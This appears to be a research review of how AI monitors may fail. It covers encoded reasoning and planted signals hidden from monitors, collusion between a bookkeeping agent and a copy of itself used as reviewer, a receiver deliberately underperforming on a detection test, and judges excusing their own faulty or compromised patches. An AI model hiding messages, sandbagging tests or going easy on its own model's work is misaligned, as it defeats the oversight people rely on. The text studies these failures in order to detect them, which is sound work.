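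One of the six codes resembled the tone in the earlier experiment. The summaries presented the same education and job as strengths for English applicants and as worries for Welsh ones. The sentinel reached only 72% on this code, compared with 88% in the earlier experiment, possibly because the first sentinel was free to follow the tone, while the second had learned from ordinary summaries to look at the finances. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this only tentatively suggests that a sentinel's training can determine whether a tone counts as public or private.

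### From encoded reasoning to planted signals and style

The test applies to encoded reasoning without adaptation. The developer gives the bookkeeping agent and a sentinel the same coded note and asks both whether the invoice is a duplicate.

That question would not detect a planted signal. In that case the working mentions the duplicate openly, so the copy and an honest monitor would gain equally from reading it and the gap would be zero. The question has to be about the request for leniency, which the copy can read and the honest monitor can't.

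The copy may not answer such a question honestly, but if the developer can replay its verdicts, they can serve as the answer. For example, the developer can collect notes on the same payments from two set-ups, one in which the agent gains from leniency and one in which it doesn't. The developer then shows the notes to the copy and to an honest monitor, and checks how well each one's verdicts predict which set-up a note came from. Suppose half the notes come from each set-up, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the copy's verdicts predict the set-up 90% of the time and the honest monitor's only 50%, the gains are 0.40 and 0, and the normalised gap is 1.

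The signal is only one bit, but Anwar and colleagues point out that a single decisive bit can produce a large gap, while a long hidden message irrelevant to the question produces none. However, the gap is an average, so a rarely used signal would barely affect it. The developer therefore has to test the situations in which the agent would have a reason to use the signal.

Input-feature collusion is different because there is nothing to decode. Anwar and colleagues don't apply their measure to self-recognition, so this example is an inference from their definition. Suppose a developer mixes notes from the bookkeeping agent with an equal number from another company's model, then asks the copy and an equally able sentinel who wrote each one. The copy gets 80% right and the sentinel 60%. Guessing would give 50%, so the gains over that are 0.30 and 0.10, and the normalised gap is 0.67. By the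 definition, the notes are steganographic with respect to the question "who wrote this?", even though the agent wrote in its usual style.

This could happen only if a model is better than other readers at spotting its own text. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited models' written reasoning and found that the models were only modestly good at noticing, and about as good with other models' reasoning as with their own. This gives some reason to doubt that models have such an advantage, since a model that did might be expected to notice edits to its own reasoning more easily. However, noticing an edit isn't the same as recognising an author.

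If the authorship gap exists, it shows that the copy has information the sentinel lacks, but not that anyone meant to provide it. Anwar and colleagues accept that the measure can't separate deliberate hiding from an accidental difference between readers, and they give an example with no hidden content. Both readers receive a noisy measurement of a quantity that is either 0 or 1. The receiver sensibly answers 1 whenever the measurement is above a half, and is right 69% of the time. The sentinel is so limited that it always answers 1 and is right half the time, so the normalised gap is 1.

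They suggest repeating the test with several sentinels of different ability. If the gap persists with highly capable ones, a mere difference in ability becomes a less likely explanation. This would help with the noisy measurement, but probably not with authorship. If the copy recognises the notes because it is the same model, a more capable sentinel would still lack that advantage, and the gap would persist just as it would with a private code. Also asking both readers about the payment would be more informative. A coded note should produce a gap on "is this invoice a duplicate?", whereas a difference in style alone should produce one only on "who wrote this?".

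The measure also does not capture whether a text looks innocent. A note written entirely in Rot13 can have a normalised gap of 1, although anyone can see that it looks odd. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) therefore scores suspiciousness separately, on a scale from 1 to 10. It reports that, under prompting and two kinds of training, models learn to send hidden messages or to reason in code more readily than to do steganographic reasoning. So a large gap is at present more likely to come from a text that looks strange than from one that looks normal, and a developer who finds a large gap should also check the text with an ordinary monitor.

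### When a developer can run the test

A developer has to be able to show both readers the same text and observe their responses without letting those responses do any damage. For example, the bookkeeping agent could send its payments to a simulated bank. The hidden content also has to take effect while the test is running. If the agent's note contains a coded reminder to raise a supplier's limit next quarter, a test that ends with today's payment won't reveal it. Anwar and colleagues consider such delayed effects the main security weakness of their approach. They argue that a model's written reasoning on a single task usually meets all these conditions.

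The test also has to include whatever the receiver needs to use the code. Suppose "lantern" means "duplicate" on even dates and "not a duplicate" on odd ones. If the developer removes the date, the agent can't use the word any better than the sentinel can, so the gap is zero until the date is restored. The paper proves that such blind spots exist in general. The missing condition could be as subtle as whether the model believes it is being tested.

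A long list of questions helps but can't guarantee that a text contains no hidden information. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list, some text could hide information and still show no gap on any of the questions. That information must be useless for answering every question on the list, so each new question leaves less that can stay hidden. For a company worried mainly about duplicate payments and spending limits, a code that reveals nothing about either may be tolerable.

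A receiver that recognises the test could also answer badly on purpose, which would lower its gain and close the gap. Anwar and colleagues think this would be difficult. An agent that suddenly got nothing from its own notes would attract attention, so it would have to do about as well as the sentinel. In the example with gains of 0.45 and 0.10, it would have to score close to 60% without being told the sentinel's score or which model the sentinel was. This argument is weaker if the agent can guess which model its developer would use as the sentinel.

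### Finding a sentinel

The definition assumes that the receiver and the sentinel read plain text equally well and differ only in whether they know the code. It is unclear whether any model meets that requirement.

A close relative of the receiver would have similar ability, but it might also be able to decode the message. In the letter-pair cipher experiment, the receiver recovered the detail in 87% of cases after training on 5,000 examples, while an ordinary GPT-4.1 with no training in the cipher recovered it in 80%. The normalised gap was only 0.10, although few people would call the text readable. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the two models may represent the cipher's patterns in similar ways.

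A model from a different generation avoids some of this overlap but has other differences. GPT-5 recovered the detail from the same texts in only 30% of cases. The researchers found that it often returned an empty answer, and they suspect that its safety training made it refuse to process ciphered text. The test scores a sentinel's refusal as a failure to decode, so the gap of 0.65 may have had little to do with how well the cipher hid the detail.

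For comparison, developers could also use the version of the producer from before the training they suspect created a code, as the researchers did with the loan summaries. That version is available and closely related, but training usually improves a model's skills too. If the trained agent has become better at following long financial notes, it will gain more from them than the earlier version does, and part of the gap will reflect that improvement.

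A weaker model may be easier to trust as a monitor, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a related measure for choosing one. Its "transfer utility" is based on how often a weaker model reaches the right answer when it sees part or all of a stronger model's correct reasoning. This directly tests whether a weaker monitor could follow the reasoning. However, a low score may mean that the stronger model skipped steps it didn't need to write out, rather than that it encoded them.

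Anwar and colleagues also suggest using people, or models that approximate human understanding, as a fixed standard. A text would then count as steganographic if it carried decision-relevant information that people couldn't access. This drops the requirement of equal ability and answers a different question, but a company may care about that question more, since its staff have to be able to check what the agent is doing. The standard would also become stricter as agents become more capable, because they may write sound reasoning that is too difficult for a human reviewer.

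Whichever sentinel a developer picks, somebody has to check that it matches the receiver on plain text, which requires text known to be plain. This is a milder form of the problem that the measure was meant to avoid, and it is easier to solve because the developer needs only some readable examples, not a full description of normal reasoning. For example, an accountant could write out the working for a few hundred invoices, and the developer could test whether the agent and the sentinel gain equally from it. Equal gains would still leave some doubt, because the agent may be more practised at reading its own style than an accountant's.

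## Can models recognise their own text?

Input-feature collusion can happen only if the copy can tell that its own model wrote the bookkeeping agent's note. Researchers call this ability *self-recognition*, and since 2024 they have disagreed about whether language models have it. "Self" here means only that the model judging the text is the same one that wrote it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, use the word without claiming that a model has any notion of itself.

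### Early results that didn't agree

Panickssery and colleagues showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 two summaries of the same news article and asked each model which one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when the other summary was by a person or one of the other two models. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from a person's but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When shown only one summary, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than guessing. Even GPT-4 nearly always denied authorship, but it was slightly less confident when the summary was its own.

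A few months later, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested ten models with a method based on banks' security questions. The models wrote questions meant to reveal who was answering. All ten then answered them without knowing their purpose, and each tried to pick out its own answer from a small set. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were picking the best answer, regardless of which model had written it. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 also chose Opus's answer over its own about 70% of the time. Weaker models generally picked stronger models' answers as their own, and the pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred.

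Some models scored over 90% on particular questions, often because their answers contained a giveaway. Llama 3 70B, for example, tends to open by complimenting the user. It found its own answer 80% of the time when there was such an opening and 67% of the time when there was neither that nor a refusal.

Models can also use length to recognise their own text. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that this small chat model could often tell its texts from those of other models, but that it was relying on its own texts often being longer. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model lost most of this ability, although it could still tell its own writing from a person's.

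Using length as a cue may not be cheating. The chat model tends to write at length, and its answers may reflect real knowledge of its own style. The base model, which hadn't been through chat training, also picked up on the difference in length but attributed the longer text to someone else.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported the most negative result. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then read all the texts and chose the writer of each one from a list of the ten models. They were right between 10 and 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four models named themselves at all, and one of them, GPT-4.1, did so every time.

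To pass this test, a model must recognise its own name as well as its own writing. In its reasoning, GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake because it believed that OpenAI hadn't released such a model yet. A model that makes this mistake could find its own text familiar and still give the wrong answer.

Bai and colleagues also asked each model a simpler yes-or-no question, whether it had written a given text. The models were right 82.1% of the time on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. Both scores are below the 90% a model would get by always answering "no", since each model had written only a tenth of the texts.

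But a model that scores below 90% may still have some ability to recognise its own text. Suppose a model says "yes" to 70% of its own texts and 30% of the others. It can tell them apart to some extent, yet its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 70%, compared with 90% for a model that never says "yes".

### How the test changes the answer

In August 2026, St. Amand and colleagues argued in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that the earlier studies disagreed largely because they used different tests. The team tested up to 21 models from seven companies on several forms of the same task, and 13 of the models took part in every form. The texts were responses to 250 prompts, and the competing author was always another language model, which makes the test harder than the early comparisons with human writers.

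The researchers tested the judging models with both pairs of texts and single texts. With a pair, a model has about twice as much text to go on and can look for differences, but it can also simply claim the better text as its own. With single texts, it can deny having written any of them. To stop this from inflating the score, the researchers gave equal weight to a model's accuracy on its own texts and its accuracy on other models' texts, so a model that always says "no" gets 50%. Accuracy was typically higher with pairs, and the ranking of the models also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with pairs and eighth with single texts.

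The researchers also varied where the text appeared. In one version, the user pasted it into a message. In the other, it appeared in the conversation as if the judging model had just written it, and the user then explained that someone might have replaced it. Typical accuracy was lower in the second version. St. Amand and colleagues don't test why, but one plausible reason is that text in a model's own turn is normally text it wrote, and here the model had to disregard that cue. Both arrangements occur in monitoring. If a follow-up question asks a coding agent to review its own patch, the patch is already in the agent's own turn, whereas a separate copy of the agent receives it as outside material.

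Results also varied across the four tasks: summarising how-to articles, answering everyday requests, answering sensitive questions and writing code. When shown pairs of texts, Qwen 3.0 80B recognised about 95% of its summaries. GPT-OSS 120B did unusually well on single answers to sensitive questions, probably because it refuses most such questions and its refusals are easy to recognise. A developer who measured recognition only on summaries would therefore learn little about how well the same model recognises its own code.

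### Claiming the better text

St. Amand and colleagues also found the habit that Davidson and colleagues had described, in which a model claims as its own whichever text it considers better. They call this the *quality heuristic*. To measure it, they used ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They subtracted the author model's rating from the judge model's and looked at how accuracy changed with the difference.

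For pairs in the user's message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 rating points in the judge's favour. On the fitted line, accuracy is 60% when judge and author have equal ratings, about 90% when the author is rated 200 points lower, and about 30% when the author is rated 200 points higher. A judge that is right 30% of the time does worse than guessing, so it can tell the two texts apart but usually claims the wrong one.

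The rating difference explained 23 to 34% of the variation in a judge's accuracy on a given task, depending on the format. The researchers also repeated the test, asking about quality instead of authorship. With pairs, the average answers to the two questions rose and fell together, with one explaining 61 to 89% of the variation in the other.

The heuristic doesn't account for everything, though, because most judges still did better than chance against authors with the same rating.

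| How the judge saw the text | Average accuracy at equal ratings | Judges above 50% | Judges whose whole 95% interval was above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, in the user's message | 59.9% | 21 of 23 | 17 |
| Single text, in the user's message | 54.0% | 19 of 23 | 19 |
| Pair, as the judge's own turns | 59.8% | 12 of 12 | 9 |
| Single text, as the judge's own turn | 51.6% | 8 of 12 | 8 |

These figures come from a line fitted to all the comparisons, including many between models with very different ratings. In the hardest format, no judge was more than five percentage points from chance, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 54.4%. A monitor could seldom use recognition that weak to identify who wrote a particular note. But the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show what the strongest models of autumn 2026 can do.

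The researchers also repeated the analysis using only judges and authors within 20 rating points of each other. Across all the pairs, a judge's rating correlated with its accuracy at recognising its own text at 0.58 to 0.80, depending on the task. In the restricted set, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. Much of the stronger models' apparent skill at recognising their text may therefore have come from writing better than their competitors. However, the restricted set was small, and a larger share of its comparisons were between models from the same company, which may write alike.

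### "Mine" or just "good"?

Equal Arena ratings don't rule out the quality heuristic, because they measure people's preferences. A model's preferences may be different, and the same training shaped both those preferences and its prose. Davidson and colleagues suspect that models claim the answers they consider best because training pushes them towards answers that earn a high reward, so a model may treat any such answer as one it could have written. If the copy prefers orderly checks and short sentences, and the bookkeeping agent writes that way, the copy will claim the agent's notes over those of an equally rated rival without recognising who wrote them.

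Suppose a developer has 100 pairs of notes, each with one by the agent and one by a rival model. In a separate conversation, the copy says which note in each pair is better, and it prefers the agent's in 80 pairs. If it claims whichever note it prefers as its own, it will name the right author in 80 pairs. If it ignores quality and recognises its own model's prose four times out of five, it will also be right in about 80, so the overall score can't distinguish the two cases.

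The 20 pairs in which the copy prefers the rival's note can show whether it recognises its own model's writing or just claims the note it prefers. A copy that claims the note it prefers gets all 20 wrong, while one that recognises its own model's writing gets about 16 right. The test therefore needs pairs in which the model considers someone else's text better than its own. If the copy sees one text at a time, the developer can use notes by both authors that the copy scored equally for quality, and check whether it still claims its own model's notes more often.

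St. Amand and colleagues asked about both authorship and quality, but they compared average answers across models and tasks instead of sorting individual pairs in this way. Panickssery and colleagues did look at individual pairs. For GPT-3.5 on one set of news summaries, the correlation between recognising its own summary and preferring it was 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some recognition may therefore not depend on quality, but some of the disagreement was surely noise, since GPT-3.5 reversed 58% of its preferences when the two summaries swapped places.

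A developer has a practical reason to find out whether a monitor can recognise its own model's text or only good writing. A copy that labels all good writing as its own would do the same with a well-written note from another company's model, and it might fail to recognise a clumsy note by the bookkeeping agent.

### What could give the author away

If a model can recognise its own text regardless of quality, something else in the text must identify the author, and style is the obvious candidate. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 write short texts on varied topics in Bemba and Aymara, two languages for which models have little training data. They measured how many short runs of letters the texts had in common. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when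 the topics differed. In Bemba, GPT-4.1's texts scored 37.8 for similarity to one another and about 32 for similarity to the other two models' texts. Xu and colleagues think that such patterns are minimal in languages with plenty of training data, so an English payment note would probably contain weaker stylistic clues to its author.

A recognisable style helps a model identify its own text only if the model has accurate information about that style. In the study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 treated the phrase "not merely X but Y" as evidence that Claude had written a text. Gemini had written it, and Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model.

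Characteristic errors could also reveal which model wrote a text. About 22% of the texts that Gemini wrote for Xu and colleagues got stuck repeating the same words, compared with about 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. An outsider could use that difference to guess the author, but a copy of the model that wrote the text may find this harder because it may not recognise mistakes that it would have made itself.

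A model's own text may also seem more familiar to it. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds each word easy to predict from the words before it:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each one. If it gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. A model's own text should have a lower perplexity under that model than text written by others, because the model generated the words from its own predictions.

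*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) tested whether models can recognise their own text, using news summaries of one or two sentences written by one of four small models or by BBC journalists. When a model was given the original article and instructions, perplexity separated its summaries from the journalists' almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.97. Without them, the AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Presumably the names and facts in a summary are hard for a model to predict without the article, whoever wrote the summary. A monitor given a payment note without the conversation that led to it would have the same difficulty.

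The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity as it read each summary. Even when the model was not shown the article, the classifier's AUROC was at least 0.98, so the activity clearly differed depending on who had written the summary. Models' answers reflect much less of this information. When Ackerman and Panickssery showed Llama3-8b-Instruct single summaries of BBC articles, it was more inclined to claim its own summary than the human one in only 61% of cases. For a closely related Llama model, the classifier's AUROC, which measures roughly the same thing, was 0.99.

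The classifier learned from labelled examples, which the model didn't have. Information inside a network isn't necessarily available to the model when it answers a question. The classifier also had only to distinguish a model's summaries from human ones, so it may have detected machine writing in general.

A model may not rely on familiarity when asked whether it wrote a text. *From Simulation to Enaction* reports that the extra confidence models have when reading their own text is essentially absent in the smallest models tested, grows with size, and appears only after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The researchers also asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. The model appeared to compare the text with the topic it had planned to write about. When the researchers altered its stored record of the question so that it seemed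 to have planned to write about haggis, it denied writing an answer that it had chosen freely. Changing only the part of its internal activity that tracks surprise did not have this effect.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a check of this kind, comparing the text with what the model intended to write, might explain self-recognition more generally. It couldn't help the copy in the bookkeeping case, which reads the agent's note in a new conversation and has no earlier intention to compare it with. The copy would have to rely on clues in the note itself.

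### Training a model to recognise itself

A model that recognises its own text poorly can learn to do it well. Panickssery and colleagues raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to over 90% with 500 training examples. St. Amand and colleagues tested whether this kind of learning carries over to other test formats by training three small models on some formats and testing them on others.

The skill carried over unevenly between formats. After training on everyday requests in other formats, Qwen 3.0 30B improved by 56 percentage points on pairs of texts in the user's message and by 13 points on single texts in its own turn. Llama 3.1 8B gained between 4 and 13 points depending on the format, and GPT-OSS 20B hardly changed. Transfer between kinds of writing was also uneven. After training on other tasks, Qwen gained 33 points on code but lost 28 on sensitive questions.

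The researchers also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, and it continued to do so in most of the formats and tasks it hadn't trained on. The training had therefore taught it which texts to claim, regardless of which model had written them. When the researchers used the trained models as judges, some also gave higher rankings to the text they had learned to claim.

St. Amand and colleagues suspect that models might learn to recognise their own text by accident, through training on related tasks. For example, a company could train its payment reviewer to spot notes written by a different AI system, to guard against fraud. The reviewer might then start to recognise the bookkeeping agent's notes as its own model's work, even if it had failed an earlier test of self-recognition.

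## From recognising one's own text to excusing it

Suppose the copy can tell that its own model wrote the bookkeeping agent's note about invoice 311. It might still report the duplicate payment, just as an examiner who knows a candidate's handwriting can still mark the paper fairly. For input-feature collusion to explain the miss, four claims have to be true:

1. The monitor can recognise output from its own model.
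2. It can do so in the form in which it does its checking, such as a single note in a new conversation.
3. Recognising the output changes its verdict.
4. It changes the verdict in order to protect the producer.

Models can usually recognise their own text only weakly when they see one text at a time. Weak recognition would make leniency easy to notice. Suppose the copy attributes to its own model 54% of that model's notes and 46% of other models' notes, which is about the accuracy that *Self-Generated Text Recognition* found for single texts by equally rated models. If the copy excused every bad note it attributed to its own model, it would also excuse nearly half of other models' bad notes. A developer who tested it on other models' mistakes would soon see that it was a poor monitor. Better recognition would make the leniency more selective and harder to spot.

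Most recent experiments bear on the next step, from recognition to a changed verdict.

### Good work or favoured work?

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output by others. The main difficulty in measuring it is separating it from real differences in quality. Suppose 90 of the bookkeeping agent's 100 notes are correct, and 70 of a rival model's 100. A copy of the agent that reviews them without error passes 90 of the agent's notes and 70 of the rival's. It appears to prefer its own model strongly, although it has judged every note correctly.

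One way around this is to have several models judge one another and subtract each author's general appeal. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, did this in October with data from an earlier experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models had each described 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five then chose between a model's description and a person's. Let y be the share of choices in which judge j preferred author i's text to the human one. Żatuchin fitted

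yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how much author i's text appeals to judges in general, bⱼ is how much judge j favours model-written text in general, and eᵢⱼ is noise. The bracket is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference models show for their own text. Because every model judged every model, γ is the difference between two averages. For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time, so γ is 1.3 percentage points.

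Over all three sets of texts, the premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To check whether chance could produce this, Żatuchin recalculated the premium for all 120 ways of pairing the five judges with the five authors, treating each judge's paired author as its own. In 17 of the 120, the premium was at least as large as with the real pairing (p = 0.14). The models' shared taste was much stronger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77 to 95% of cases, while people did so in 36%.

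This analysis would almost certainly have detected a premium of five points, but it could easily have missed one of two or three. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing an appealing film summary is a very different task from spotting a duplicate payment. Żatuchin discloses a business interest, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. The average may also hide differences between judges. Yang and colleagues, whom Żatuchin cites, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality, and eight favoured their own answers while nine marked them down.

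### Looking only at mistakes

Monitors matter most when the work is bad, so another approach is to leave good work out of the comparison. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), 12 models checked answers against rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. Some of the answers were programs written for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. For these, each criterion was whether the program would pass a particular test, which the researchers could verify by running the test.

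They first measured how often a judge J wrongly passes tests that author G's programs fail:

O(J, G) = failed tests that J marks as passed / all tests that G's programs fail

They then divided the judge's rate for its own programs, O(J, J), by its average rate for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means that the judge excuses its own failures as often as those of unrelated models, and a ratio of 2 means that it excuses its own twice as often.

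GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio, at about 20. It wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests, or 38%, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models. The other 11 judges had ratios between 0.8 and 6. Some of GPT-5's ratio could come from the quality of its programs, because a strong programmer's mistakes are subtler and harder to catch. But Pombal and colleagues found that on 209 tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs had failed, GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to excuse its own failure as Claude's.

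The remaining explanation involves no favouritism. GPT-5 may have the same misunderstanding as judge that it had as author, and so be unable to see the mistake. Matching the difficulty of the tests doesn't rule this out, because a mistake that most judges see easily can be hard to see for the model that made it. The study's result for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, fits this explanation well. Its ratio was 6 for its own programs and 9 for GPT-5's. A judge that favoured text it recognised as its own would presumably favour its own programs most, whereas related models may well share misunderstandings.

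Żatuchin describes a similar problem in a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, where models answering questions favoured passages they had written themselves by nearly 15 points. A passage written by a model repeats what that model would have answered anyway, so the experiment could not separate a preference for one's own text from agreement with its content.

### Recognised and unrecognised failures

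Pombal and colleagues came closer to testing recognition. They asked nine open-weight judges, which anyone can download, whether they had written each output. They then split each judge's own outputs into those for which it answered yes and the rest, and calculated the ratio for each group. Besides LiveCodeBench, they used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple instructions such as avoiding commas, and HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations.

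| | Judge recognised its own output | Judge did not recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |

On LiveCodeBench, judges were 88% more likely to excuse their own failures than an unrelated model's if they recognised the output as their own, and 28% less likely if they didn't. This looks like good evidence that recognition leads to leniency, and the researchers interpret it as consistent with the link Panickssery and colleagues found between the two.

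The lower figure is odd because a judge that fails to recognise its own program should treat it like anyone else's, which would give a ratio of about 1, but the judge was stricter. On HealthBench, the judges treated the outputs they recognised almost exactly like other models' and were harsh only on those they didn't recognise. Both results make more sense if a judge reaches its verdict before deciding whether the text is its own. Models tend to claim text they think is good, so a judge that overlooks the bug may pass the program and claim it, while one that notices the bug may fail the program and disown it. Comparing recognised with unrecognised outputs can't show which came first, because the researchers observed the judges' claims and did not control them.

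Familiarity, in the simple sense of predictable text, doesn't account for all of the leniency. Among the LiveCodeBench outputs that were most predictable to each judge, word by word, the ratio was still 1.48. The judging format mattered more, as self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two outputs than when they checked one against a rubric. A monitor's task is usually closer to checking one output against a rubric.

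### The same answer before different judges

A third design keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

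bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2. An answer's quality doesn't increase the bias, because a good answer ranks higher with every judge.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated patient consultations, the average was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. These results are hard to reconcile with the tiny self-preference Żatuchin found, though these models are newer and a long medical answer leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between two product descriptions.

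These results still don't show that the judges recognised their own text. A model that favours thorough answers will write them and rank them highly. A model that has learned a false claim about a drug will include it in its answer and later mark it as accurate. In both cases the judge agrees with the author because they are the same model, and this can happen without the judge identifying whose answer it is reading.

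For 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking with the author's name on each answer. The judges' bias towards their own answers fell by about 0.09 places. It should have risen if the bias came from knowing which answers were their own, at least for judges that had not already guessed. Judges may have corrected for a bias they expected people to look for, but the simplest reading is that most of the preference came from the content of the answers.

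### Changing what a judge takes to be its own

Researchers can get better evidence by keeping the texts the same and changing which ones a judge identifies as its own. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* reports an August 2026 experiment in which researchers trained small models to identify either their own text or another model's as theirs, then had them rank answers to 805 everyday instructions.

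After training to pick their own text out of pairs, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own text 0.76 places higher and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. When the researchers instead trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to identify a larger GPT-OSS model's text as its own, ranked that text 0.33 places higher. Answer quality can't explain these changes, because the answers were the same before and after training. Shared misunderstandings can't easily explain them either, since GPT-OSS came to rank the answers of a different company's model higher.

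This is the most direct evidence that recognition can change a verdict, but it has gaps. The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked its own text lower after training in five of seven conditions. The researchers did not check whether the new rankings were less accurate, so it is unknown whether the judges had begun to excuse mistakes or had only reordered answers of similar quality. The shifts were also largest when the training looked most like the ranking task. Training a model to pick one author's text from a pair may just teach it to pick that text whenever it has to choose. A useful control would be to train a model to pick the same texts in reply to a question unrelated to authorship. If those texts rose just as much in the rankings, recognition would explain little of the shift.

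Telling a judge who wrote something is a simpler intervention. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a list of 200 ready-made story elements, to try to exclude writing style, and asked each to select the 20 most useful for a single story. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model's choices were still distinctive enough that a simple program could identify the right model for about half the selections, compared with a tenth by guessing.

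Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. But the models whose selections they liked best were mostly the ones that every judge liked. The researchers left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, and corrected for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. After that, judges scored their own selections 0.003 points higher on average. This is some evidence against taste as the explanation for the medical results, because a model that simply liked its own kind of choice should have preferred its own selections here too. However, a list of 20 story elements may show much less of a model's taste than a full answer to a doctor.

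Labels did change the scores. Selections marked as the judge's own averaged 4.9, compared with 4.5 for those marked as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Quality is an unlikely explanation, because Chae and colleagues chose pairs of selections that the same judge had scored almost equally without labels. A belief about authorship can therefore shift a score by itself, although in this test the labels had to supply that belief.

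### Self-attribution bias

A monitor may not need an explicit statement that an action was its own, because the conversation can imply this, as when a coding agent reviews the patch it has just written. *Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to judge the same action more leniently when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

Khullar and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with ten models and three ways of presenting an action. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the second version, it appeared in the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the action and rated it in the same response. The judge and the action were the same in all three versions, so if a judge caught a fault in one version and missed it in another, neither the action's quality nor a permanent inability to detect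 the fault could explain the difference.

One set of actions consisted of patches for real software problems, and tests showed which ones worked. When models rated the correctness of their own patches in a new conversation, their AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model rated it in the same response as the patch. At an AUROC of 0.89, a model rates a faulty patch above a working one in 11 of 100 pairs, compared with 1 in 100 at 0.99. The AUROC fell mainly because ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones.

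The researchers also collected compromised patches, which models had written after following unsafe instructions hidden in the code. In one setting, a monitor was five times more likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own work. Individual ratings sometimes reversed completely. For example, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of some leaks of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it appeared to have leaked the documents itself. Reversals towards greater strictness were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason longer before it answered did not consistently help.

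Stating authorship alone had little effect. When the prompt for a new conversation said that the model had written the patch, or that another model had, average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. This differs only modestly from the result of Chae and colleagues, whose labels moved scores by about 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, equivalent to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Their judges were also rating the promise of a story, which is more subjective than rating a security flaw.

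### Would a copy in a new conversation go easy?

The bookkeeping agent's reviewer is a separate copy that reads the note in a new conversation, so it isn't in the position that produced the strongest bias. Two comparisons in the study by Khullar and colleagues help show what might happen in its case.

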